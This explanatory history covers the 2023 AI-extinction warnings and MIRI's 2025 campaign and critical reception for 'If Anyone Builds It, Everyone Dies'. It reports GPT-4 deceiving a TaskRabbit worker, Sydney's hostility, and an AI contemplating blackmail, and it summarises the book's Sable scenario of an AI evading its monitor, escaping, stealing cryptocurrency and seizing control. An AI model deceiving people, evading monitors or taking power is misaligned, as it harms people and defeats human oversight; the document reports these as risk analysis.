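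His demands in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* followed from that estimate. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and all large training runs, with no exceptions for armies. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and to lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

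He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was what it took.

At the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he explained that he was so blunt because he believed politicians would agree to something this large only if they realized that their own children would otherwise die.

Much of the reaction was about the airstrikes. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his own policy might cause. The headline was fair about his priorities, but it left out that he proposed airstrikes to enforce an international agreement and hoped never to need them. The strength of Vice's objection depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. A small risk of nuclear war is worth accepting to prevent a near-certain catastrophe, but the proposal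 looks reckless if the chance is one in a hundred. Yudkowsky later posted clarifications on Twitter.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had spent decades developing neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and LeCun. He had not signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticize companies in public while he worked for one. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He added that Google had acted responsibly and that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. His age also played a part in his decision, so resigning was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a younger researcher.

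CAIS published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The signatories said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. In a short preface, CAIS said that people found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

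Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, along with more than 100 other AI professors. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of their companies, also signed, as did Gates and the musician Grimes. LeCun had not signed when the statement appeared. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

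| | Pause letter | TIME article | CAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst danger named | Loss of control of civilization | The death of everyone | Extinction |
| Reasons given | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody understands or can control | Nobody knows how to make a superhuman machine care about people | None |
| Request | Stop the largest training runs for six months | Stop them worldwide, indefinitely, by force if necessary | Make the risk a priority |
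| Immediate cost to the leading companies | Delay | Most of their AI business | None |

FLI's January 2015 letter had attracted a wide range of researchers by not mentioning extinction. The CAIS statement attracted a similar range while focusing on extinction, but it gave no reasons and proposed no policy.

### Could anyone still say that no expert was worried?

In 2015 a skeptic could point out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and Scott Alexander had to search for quotations to show that some researchers agreed with them. By June 2023 two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for deep learning had signed a one-sentence statement about extinction from AI, so the claim that no real expert was worried was clearly false.

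Some of the names on the CAIS statement are more surprising than the total number of signatories. Brundage had cited Bengio for the view that AI might hit a wall of complexity. Eric Horvitz had said in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. Peter Norvig's textbook includes the objection that some problems may have hard limits. Bengio, Horvitz and Norvig all signed. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since a person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to treat it as a priority, as Irene did in November.

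A weaker form of the objection still applied. LeCun's disagreement showed that experts were divided, and a list of signatures can't show what share of them agreed, for the reason Grace gave in 2017. Knowing how to build neural networks is also different from knowing how to predict their effects on civilization. Hinton's surprise at the progress of his own field shows how hard such predictions are, which also counts against confident predictions that nothing will go wrong.

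### Were the warnings advertising?

Critics also questioned the signatories' motives. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) suggested that the CAIS statement appealed to Altman and Amodei because it had so little detail. The statement "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without committing them to anything that might limit their options. If a company says that its product might one day end the world, investors may conclude that the product is very powerful.

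Horváthová relates this charge to older research on how myths about technology are used as marketing. Around the turn of the century, investors would fund almost any company that claimed a link to the internet, whatever it could actually do. She also cites Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore, who argue that critics of AI, as well as its promoters, help build its myth. If they are right, even a hostile article about superintelligence could help a company that claims to be building it.

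A second possible motive was to limit competition. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The lawyers and tests needed for a license are easier for a large company to afford than for a new rival.

The critics' best evidence is that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement, which required nothing of them, but not the pause letter, which would have delayed their products. Two heads of smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, did sign the letter. However, a company head could believe in the danger and still think a pause useless unless everyone observed it. FLI made this point on the companies' behalf, writing that they might want to pause but feel competitive pressure to continue.

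Some evidence also counts against the charge that the warnings were made for publicity. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton had just left his job at an AI company, and most of the professors were not selling chatbots. Telling the public that a product could kill them also invites regulators to examine it, which makes it an oddly risky way to seek publicity.

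An example with invented numbers shows how much a commercial motive can weaken a signature as evidence of the signer's beliefs. Suppose a company head would sign the statement 90 percent of the time if he believed in the danger, and 60 percent of the time, for the publicity, if he didn't. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that he believed in it should raise that only to 60 percent after seeing his signature. A retired professor might sign 80 percent of the time if he believed in the danger and 10 percent if he didn't, so his signature should move the same reader from 50 to about 89 percent. Critics and defenders of the company heads mostly disagree about the 60 percent figure, which neither side has a good way to measure. In either case, the signature is evidence only of what the signer believes, and he may be mistaken.

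Critics also said FLI's letter fueled hype about AI. FLI replied that AI systems already rivaled people at many tasks, that no known law of nature prevented more powerful ones, and that many laboratories were openly trying to build them. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added. For readers who still thought human-level AI was hype, it gave two examples of risks that didn't depend on it. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing drugs could design biochemical weapons. In a test, GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

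### Did they distract from present harms?

The other common criticism was that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Fortune named propaganda and bias as the immediate, demonstrable risks that the letter and the statement pushed into the background. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, which FLI cited in its first footnote. She and others objected that the letter amplified "some futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" instead of addressing current problems. Gebru later criticized the attention given to AI's supposed power to act on its own, especially by people who had "poured billions of dollars into these companies." Human Rights Watch also urged scientists to focus on known risks.

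This argument assumes that attention to AI is limited and that warnings about extinction draw it away from present harms. Attention is limited in a legislature with time for only one AI bill. It is less obviously limited in the press, whose coverage of AI grew strongly after ChatGPT's release. A warning can increase the total attention to AI, and some readers who are drawn in by warnings about extinction may also read about biased algorithms.

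Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and,'" he wrote, listing bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks. The Future of Life Institute replied in the same way and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, American action against misleading claims about AI, and limits on autonomous weapons.

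These replies are stronger for the pause letter than for the CAIS statement. Two of the letter's four questions were about propaganda and jobs, and independent audits or liability rules would help against a biased hiring program as well as a superintelligence. The only AI risk the CAIS statement mentions is extinction, and Hendrycks had to raise the others separately. The first experiments to test whether such warnings make people care less about present harms found no sign that they do.

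### Did the TIME article start it?

On its British web page for Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Penguin calls his TIME article "largely responsible for sparking the current concern and discussion" about human extinction. The publisher wrote this to sell a book, but the historical claim can be checked.

The main text of the pause letter never mentions extinction. It was Yudkowsky who told a mass audience, in an article in late March, that everyone might die. A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing. The historian Niall Ferguson discussed it in a Bloomberg column in April, and the *New Yorker* quoted it in May.

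But the article appeared on the same day as the news of the pause letter and opened with a response to it, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two caused the later discussion. AI existential risk had also been a popular topic on Twitter since about the end of 2014, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given millions of people a reason to take it seriously before either text came out. Hinton said he had changed his mind because of what the new systems could do. CAIS reached its wide range of signatories with almost the opposite approach to Yudkowsky's, a statement that made no demands.

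The article probably helped to shift the discussion from losing control to dying, but there is no good evidence that most of the concern depended on it, as the publisher's phrase "largely responsible" implies. A fairer test than the publisher's word would be to count the news stories about extinction for each day from March to June 2023 and note whether they named Yudkowsky, Musk, Hinton or Altman.

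## How the 2025 campaign for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies was run

Yudkowsky's article on shutting down AI was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week in 2023. The response suggested to MIRI that the public might listen, and it began to prioritize warning the public over technical research. Its biggest project was the campaign for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The campaign got the book onto the *New York Times* bestseller lists. It is less clear how many copies people bought, or how many buyers already agreed with the book.

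### From research to warning

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to give such a machine good goals. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

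MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update early that year why it was changing course again. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, so they thought there might be less time to solve the technical problem. But the public and policymakers had also taken talk of extinction more seriously than expected. At a US Senate forum attended by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI decided to work toward an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI, and to use communications to support that work. It thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to work than any other plan it knew of.

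One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She had doubts about projects such as a popular book and thought MIRI was better placed to contribute through research. In her view, government science advisers and the heads of AI labs needed technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

In May 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy whose stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide (MIRI 2024). Its main audience was policymakers and their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI did not expect to win over a large majority of recognized AI experts, and did not think it had to.

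Several people had advised the institute's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to save her credibility for requests that politicians might grant. MIRI turned this advice down for three reasons:

- Many other organizations already took the moderate approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private.
- Audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them.
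- A worldwide shutdown was such a large request that nobody would act on it without hearing the full reason for it.

The last reason is the strongest, because a person who asks for an enormous sacrifice while describing a modest risk is hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky had explained his own bluntness in *TIME* in much the same way. The claim about numb audiences is a guess, and MIRI cited no measurements to support it. Scott Alexander, who had already given the book a blurb, noted in his review that the moderates and MIRI each sincerely held their position and also thought it was better publicity. That coincidence gives outsiders reason to be wary of both judgments.

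MIRI accepted that bluntness might lose it some invitations in the short term. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," it wrote in its strategy.

MIRI also distinguished between "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which follows the news. A person might hear about MIRI on a talk show, look up its book, and then follow its posts. MIRI thought its rock content needed work first. It proposed a short, powerful book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

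Yudkowsky's time and energy were already in short supply, so MIRI wanted other people to represent it as well and did not plan to make him more famous. MIRI wrote in its recap of 2024 that building up the communications team had become "a major focus".

### The appeal for preorders

MIRI announced the book in May 2025, four months before its publication on 16 September. In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Bensinger gave two immediate reasons why humanity was "racing to destroy itself with AI". Too few people knew about the danger, and some who did were afraid of looking silly if they spoke out. A book could inform people who didn't know, and famous endorsers might make the others less afraid to speak. Alexander had described the same effect in 2015, when the worries of Gates, Hawking and Musk made the subject easier to discuss.

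Bensinger mainly asked readers to order the book early. Preorders count as first-week sales, which determine a book's place on the bestseller lists. Orders placed by mid-June, and to a lesser extent by mid-July, also help the publisher decide how many copies to print. A larger printing gives shops more stock and therefore a reason to display the book prominently.

Whether a book becomes a bestseller can depend on when its copies sell. Suppose two books each sell 12,000 copies by the end of the year. One has no preorders and sells 750 copies a week for 16 weeks. The other sells 8,000 copies in its first week, including 7,000 preorders, and the remaining 4,000 later. On one list that Publishers Weekly (2025) printed that October, the book in 25th place had sold 3,694 copies in the week. By that standard, the second book would probably be a bestseller and the first would never come close.

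MIRI told supporters that 10,000 preorders would probably put the book on the bestseller list, that 20,000 almost certainly would, and that 50,000 would make it "the talk of the town". It also warned that bulk orders would not help, because the people who compile the lists discount them. This worried some supporters who wanted copies for their friends, and in June MIRI explained that ordering five or ten was fine but that nobody should buy copies purely to inflate the figures.

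Few authors have spent twenty years gathering readers they could appeal to in this way. A MIRI employee who did not work on the book made a similar appeal to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and include many donors to AI safety. In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the employee conceded that some people find Yudkowsky's writing off-putting or arrogant, but promised that the book was measured and didn't condescend.

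These supporters were also the people who least needed persuading. Their purchases could still help MIRI by moving the book up the bestseller list, where strangers might notice it, but they also make the book's rank weaker evidence that strangers were interested.

### The endorsers and their audiences

The announcement already carried blurbs from the British actor and writer Stephen Fry and the popular blogger Tim Urban, and Bensinger asked anyone with a famous friend to get in touch. MIRI's staff chose most recipients of advance copies by how much their endorsement would help. Personal connections mattered too. A copy reached Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, through a supporter's childhood friend, the son of an economist.

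In June, Bourgon presented Bernanke's blurb and several others in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He had expected few people to lend their names to a book with such a blunt title, and Bernanke in particular surprised him. More followed by September, according to MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, including one from Yoshua Bengio. The endorsers could reach quite different audiences:

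| Audience | Endorsers | What their names could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and readers who defer to them | Yoshua Bengio (AI), George Church (genetics), Joan Feigenbaum (computer science) | Evidence that the authors are not cranks |
| Security officials | Jon Wolfsthal, Jack Shanahan, Suzanne Spaulding, R.P. Eddy, Fiona Hill | A precedent for discussing the subject in Washington |
| Economists and financial policymakers | Ben Bernanke | The interest of a famously cautious official |
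| Fans of film, comedy and music | Stephen Fry, Mark Ruffalo, Patton Oswalt, Grimes | Attention from people who don't follow AI |
| Viewers of daytime television | Whoopi Goldberg | The same, from a familiar host |
| Trump's populist supporters | Steve Bannon | Permission to treat the danger as their own cause |

Bengio was the best qualified of these endorsers to judge the argument. Church helped develop ways of reading and editing DNA, so he can judge what a hostile AI might do with biology, but not whether an AI would be hostile. Bernanke is not an AI specialist. His endorsement is useful because readers may suspect that a book with this title is nonsense, and a Nobel laureate known for sober judgment would be unlikely to recommend it if it were.

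The officials fit the 2024 strategy, which had singled out advisers with national security experience. Wolfsthal had been President Obama's senior adviser on nuclear security. Shanahan, a retired three-star general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which coordinated the use of AI across the armed forces. Spaulding had led the part of the Department of Homeland Security that became the government's main cybersecurity agency. Eddy and Hill had both worked at the White House National Security Council.

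All five had left those posts, as had Bernanke. Bourgon wrote that many of the current members of Congress, officials and staff he had spoken to declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. This supports Bensinger's idea that fear of speaking out was part of the problem. It also means that most of the endorsements came from people who risked less by speaking publicly.

After the book came out, Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, called it "a must read for every person in this nation" on his show *War Room*, a quote MIRI (2025) posted on 20 September. Goldberg recommended it in mid-October on her talk show, *The View*, where Trump's critics are common. Neither knows more about AI than most of their viewers, but together they made it harder to dismiss the book as a cause of the left or the right. MIRI had the impression that people listened better when they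 heard about the danger from sources they already trusted.

### Praise is not always agreement

A person can recommend a book without accepting its conclusion. Three of the blurbs by former security officials show the range:

- Wolfsthal found it "a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation."
- Spaulding thought the issue demanded attention, but told readers, "You don't have to agree with the predictions or prescriptions in this book".
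- Shanahan wrote, "I'm skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction".

Wolfsthal comes close to endorsing the title's claim. Spaulding praises the book without saying whether it is right. Shanahan says he doubts it is, but allows that his doubt may reflect "a failure of imagination" and recommends taking the authors' proposals seriously.

Some of the best-known endorsers were also cautious. Bernanke recommended the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose", a far weaker claim than the book's title. Bengio, who has warned about extinction elsewhere, called the book "a thought-provoking scenario" of how AI's risks could transform the world. The security expert Bruce Schneier described it as "sober but highly readable". He had signed the 2023 CAIS statement, but two days after it appeared he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk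 of human extinction.

MIRI published the longer blurbs, with their reservations, on a web page titled *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A second page, *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's home page use shorter versions. In these, Spaulding's blurb ends before she tells readers that they needn't agree, and Schneier's ends before he addresses "both skeptics and believers". Publishers routinely trim blurbs, and MIRI kept Shanahan's doubts in the shorter version of his. But a visitor who read only the home page would probably overestimate how many of the endorsers agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares.

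Even the full set of blurbs is weak evidence of what most early readers thought, because MIRI chose whom to ask, some people never replied, and a reader who hated the book was unlikely to send one. The blurbs are better evidence that by 2025 respected people outside AI were willing to attach their names to a book about human extinction. Bourgon was excited about this too, and he had given copies to several people whose reaction he could not predict.

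### Publication and interviews

By the time of publication the campaign had a website, a publicity firm and some billboards. In August MIRI offered 50 advance copies in a giveaway on the book site Goodreads. Some supporters complained that the cover's plain white lettering on black made the book look self-published.

The book's website carried an online supplement for readers with objections, which MIRI had planned in 2024 so that the book could stay short, at about 60,000 words. The site also had an annotated draft treaty for halting the development of superintelligence and a list of discussion questions for reading groups. MIRI offered to help these groups find leaders and possibly to provide books.

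*The Atlantic* ran a long excerpt from the second chapter around the time of publication. On 12 September, the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025). Roose opened with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him, and he compared Yudkowsky to a doomsday preacher. MIRI listed the profile among the "great coverage" of the launch. The profile was good publicity, but it made Yudkowsky the public face of the campaign, which MIRI had said in 2024 it wanted to avoid.

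Soares did much of the rest. He appeared on *War Room*, and by 20 September he and Yudkowsky had also been on CNN and ABC News Live. On 25 September, he argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank (Bateman and Soares, 2025). The next day he spoke at a bookshop in Washington with Wolfsthal, who had praised the book in June.

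Other interviews reached audiences with little interest in foreign policy. MIRI (2025) reports that by December Yudkowsky and Soares had talked to NPR, CBS, the podcasters Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, and the science YouTuber Hank Green. In the terms of the 2024 strategy, these interviews were "wave" content, and the book was the "rock" that interested viewers could turn to next. Nobody has published figures on how many viewers went on to the book.

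### The rankings and the missing sales figures

On 24 September MIRI announced that the book was seventh on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth on the list for hardcover nonfiction. Both lists were dated 5 October and almost certainly covered the launch week, ending on 20 September, because the list dated 21 September covered sales up to 6 September, 15 days earlier, according to The New York Times' *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025). *Poems & Prayers* by the actor Matthew McConaughey was first on the hardcover list, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025).

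*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did better than *Superintelligence*, which came 17th on a monthly list of science books in 2014. The comparison shows little about whether the public had become more worried, because Bostrom wrote for specialists and had no such campaign. Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which spent two weeks on the general list in 2017, is a closer match because it was also written for general readers and backed by an organization.

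Neither MIRI nor the publisher, Little, Brown, appears to have released a sales figure. The most likely source for one is Circana BookScan, which collects sales data from bookshops and other sellers. Publishers Weekly (2025) used BookScan data for the bestseller rankings for the week ending 20 September, and it prints the number of copies sold beside each title on some of its lists. The book in 25th place in early October sold 3,694 copies, which suggests that a book in the top ten sold more, but this is only a rough guide because the *Times* ranks books by its own method.

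Before publication, one supporter reported that the book had about 5,000 preorders, citing an online question-and-answer session. That was half of MIRI's lowest target, but orders often increase as publication approaches. Forum users also shared projections of first-week and lifetime sales, but a chatbot had produced them, so they are not evidence of actual sales.

MIRI (2025) said that millions of people had viewed interviews with the authors. It gave no breakdown, and a view count can include people who left after a minute or count the same person twice. Still, far more people probably saw the authors than bought the book, so most of the campaign's audience probably heard a version of the argument short enough for an interview.

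MIRI thought there were signs that the campaign was working. It wrote that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, and that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but it admitted that it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. AI systems also improved a lot in 2025, which could have made politicians more receptive even without the book. In the same document, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and types of communication worked, so it had run its largest campaign without anyone dedicated to this.

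### What it cost and who paid

The book lost money for MIRI, which reported that the costs of producing and promoting it had "far exceeded any income" but did not say by how much. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. In late 2024, MIRI (2024) had projected spending $5.6 million that year. The $1.5 million increase is not a measure of the campaign's cost, because MIRI also pays for research and policy work, and some of the staff who worked on the book would have drawn salaries anyway.

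The loss is evidence against the suspicion that MIRI issued its warning to sell books. Yudkowsky and Soares had said before publication that they would not "see a dime" unless sales dramatically exceeded their expectations. Unlike Musk or Altman, they also had no AI product that might benefit from seeming dangerous. A skeptic could answer that MIRI is a nonprofit that depends on donations, and that fame attracts donors.

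In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and prominently mentioned the book's success. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million. A matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, a record for MIRI but well short of the $6 million target. In early 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

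The campaign may have helped bring in this money. More than half of the December donors were new, though they gave only 38 percent of the donations. But MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so some of the new donors may have become interested years earlier. MIRI did not report how many of them had read the book, or why Moskovitz gave. With the money, MIRI could afford to continue, but the donations are weak evidence of why the authors wrote the book, since they had been warning about AI for years.

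### Later editions

The American edition came out on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition followed two days later with a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. On the day of the American release, MIRI said that translations were "in the works" but would take time.

A New Zealand bookseller listed a paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with a release date of 30 September 2025. The bookseller's description begins with the *New York Times* ranking and then quotes Tegmark and Fry. In Britain, Vintage scheduled a £12.99 paperback for 17 September 2026, a year after the hardcover.

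## How reviewers received the 2025 book and which of its ideas spread

Many British and American newspapers and magazines reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reviewers agreed that the book was alarming but agreed on little else. Those who examined its argument most closely mainly disputed the premise that humanity will get only one chance to build superintelligence safely. Headlines repeated the book's conclusion that everyone will die much more often than the reasons for it or the condition that someone first builds superintelligence.

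### The argument, premise by premise

The book's title shortens its central claim, which The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes in full. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI. They don't predict this for a superintelligence built with very different methods after people have learned how such a machine works.

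Their reasoning starts with how companies make modern AI. An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. A chatbot's behavior depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which training repeatedly adjusts by small amounts so that the system's output scores better. Nobody chooses the individual weights or knows what most of them do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it. When "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried in 2023 to break up the marriage of Kevin Roose, the reporter who later profiled Yudkowsky, the engineers had no faulty line of code to correct.

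The next premise is that training doesn't give a system the goals its makers intended. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior while a system is weak. The book compares this to evolution. Evolution favored ancestors who had many surviving children, but it gave humans a mixture of desires, such as for sex and status, and many people now use contraception.

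They also invent Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat with delight. If it prefers artificial chat partners, it kills the people and builds those instead. If it finds certain meaningless strings of text more engaging than conversation, it collects them forever. Before it is powerful, Mink says that it wants good chats with humans, because saying so keeps the company happy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications, so its makers couldn't deduce its goals from its training.

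Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental convergence implies that a machine with nearly any goal would seek energy and materials, which humans also need. The book argues that human survival would be as unlikely a by-product of the machine's plans as a house that happens to contain a prime number of stones. It answers several objections, including that an AI might find people useful, trade with them or keep them as pets.

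They also argue that humans would lose any conflict, though they don't claim to know how. Similarly, someone who watches a beginner play Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the outcome as the "one easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to imagine.

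*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that engineers usually learn from failure, but a failed attempt to control a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The book concludes that development must stop everywhere. Its proposed treaty would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to do research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. If necessary, governments would enforce the treaty with military strikes. People could keep using existing chatbots, and specialized programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be exempt. The halt would last for decades, perhaps until humans could be made more intelligent.

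The authors are nearly certain of all this. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog, puts MIRI's estimate of the chance of extinction at roughly 95 to 99 percent and his own below 25 percent. A chain of five premises yields 95 percent only if each is about 99 percent likely, given the ones before it. A reader can therefore find every premise convincing and still think the title overstates the likelihood of extinction.

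### The story of Sable

Chapters seven to nine tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Its makers run it on all their chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable starts to think in a way that the smaller AI monitoring it doesn't catch, and it makes sure that the version the company sells to the public will also want to escape. Copies of Sable then steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit human helpers.

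Sable next releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, humanity hands Sable enormous computing power and lets AI run more of the economy. At first Sable avoids becoming fully superintelligent, because it isn't sure a smarter version would keep its goals. Once it has enough chips to solve that problem, it makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people. It may then kill them deliberately, or they may die because the waste heat from its factories boils the oceans.

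The story is an illustration, and the British publisher's page for the book calls it "one possible extinction scenario". Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told one about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to attack, and that all such stories end the same way. Showing that Sable's plan would fail doesn't refute their argument, any more than finding a mistake in one chess game shows that a beginner can beat Stockfish. But readers who find the plan absurd may also come to doubt that humans would lose.

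### Reviewers who were persuaded, or nearly

Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* of London, found the book compelling, disturbing and at times like a thriller. He thought its claims were credible but hoped they were wrong, because he saw no way to avoid the outcome. In *The Spectator*, Paul Wood also took the danger seriously but thought people could still avert it if enough of them understood it. The authors needed readers to react as Wood did, because someone who accepts the danger but considers it unavoidable has no reason to support a treaty.

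Shariatmadari (2025), reviewing the book for the *Guardian* in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, was troubled by the record of such warnings. He pointed to failed predictions of disaster, from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky had once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But Shariatmadari wrote that a person can be an overconfident, serial doom-monger "and still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book's argument. He recommended the book to anyone who cares about the future.

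Steven Levy of *Wired* instinctively found the book's scenarios too bizarre to be true, but he wasn't sure they were wrong, and he mentioned a study in which an AI contemplated blackmail. Such studies are relevant to the premise that training can produce goals nobody wanted, but they can't show whether a superintelligence would have such goals or whether humans would lose to it.

### Does it matter that engineers grow AI?

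*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, is one of the most detailed critical reviews of the book. Collier worries about superintelligence herself, but one of the ideas she disputes is that AI develops alien values because it is grown rather than written by hand. Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he assumed that programmers would write it by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. If that is the real reason, Collier argues, it makes no difference how engineers built the earlier, weaker system.

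Collier adds that growth might even help, because companies train today's most capable systems on text by humans, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Even Sydney, though unpleasant, behaved in a recognizably human way, like a jealous ex-girlfriend. Companies have since made such hostility very rare, even though ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

The authors can reply that methods that work on a chatbot may fail on a far more capable and independent system, and Collier agrees. She objects that they use the failures of current AI as evidence of danger but treat the successful repairs as irrelevant. This is a fair criticism of how they present their case, but it doesn't show that the repairs will keep working. A system can also learn to write like a person without wanting what people want.

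### One try, or several?

Collier's main objection concerns the takeoff to superintelligence. She thinks the authors' argument requires a fast one, although they devote only two sentences of the introduction to it. If AI improves steadily, engineers can watch weaker systems misbehave, correct them and apply the lessons to the next ones, so humanity would have several tries. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

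In *The Problem*, MIRI's shorter introduction to the danger, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go is a single game with clear rules, so chatbots are probably a better guide to systems that do many kinds of work.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, denies that the book's argument needs a fast takeoff. Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself much until after humans have lost power, and Harms writes that the book's authors chose this deliberately. He agrees that slow progress would help and that studying current systems is worthwhile, but he argues that practice on weaker machines is different from a second try at the dangerous one. He compares the situation to an asteroid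 detected late. Earlier space missions taught people useful things, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it.

Suppose engineers have to solve 100 problems before a superintelligence is safe. With steady progress, weaker systems might reveal 95 of them in time. The other five appear only in a machine strong enough to take over, perhaps because a weaker one gains nothing by scheming. Collier's argument works if the last five resemble the first 95, and Harms's works if even one of them is new and fatal. Neither has good evidence about those last five problems. That uncertainty is a better reason for serious worry than for concluding that "everyone dies".

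### Where is the evidence?

Other critics rejected the book's whole argument. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "are not grifters. They are just wrong", and that they had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint in the essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". They had a stake in the debate because they were defending their own AI work against critics who said it would destroy the world.

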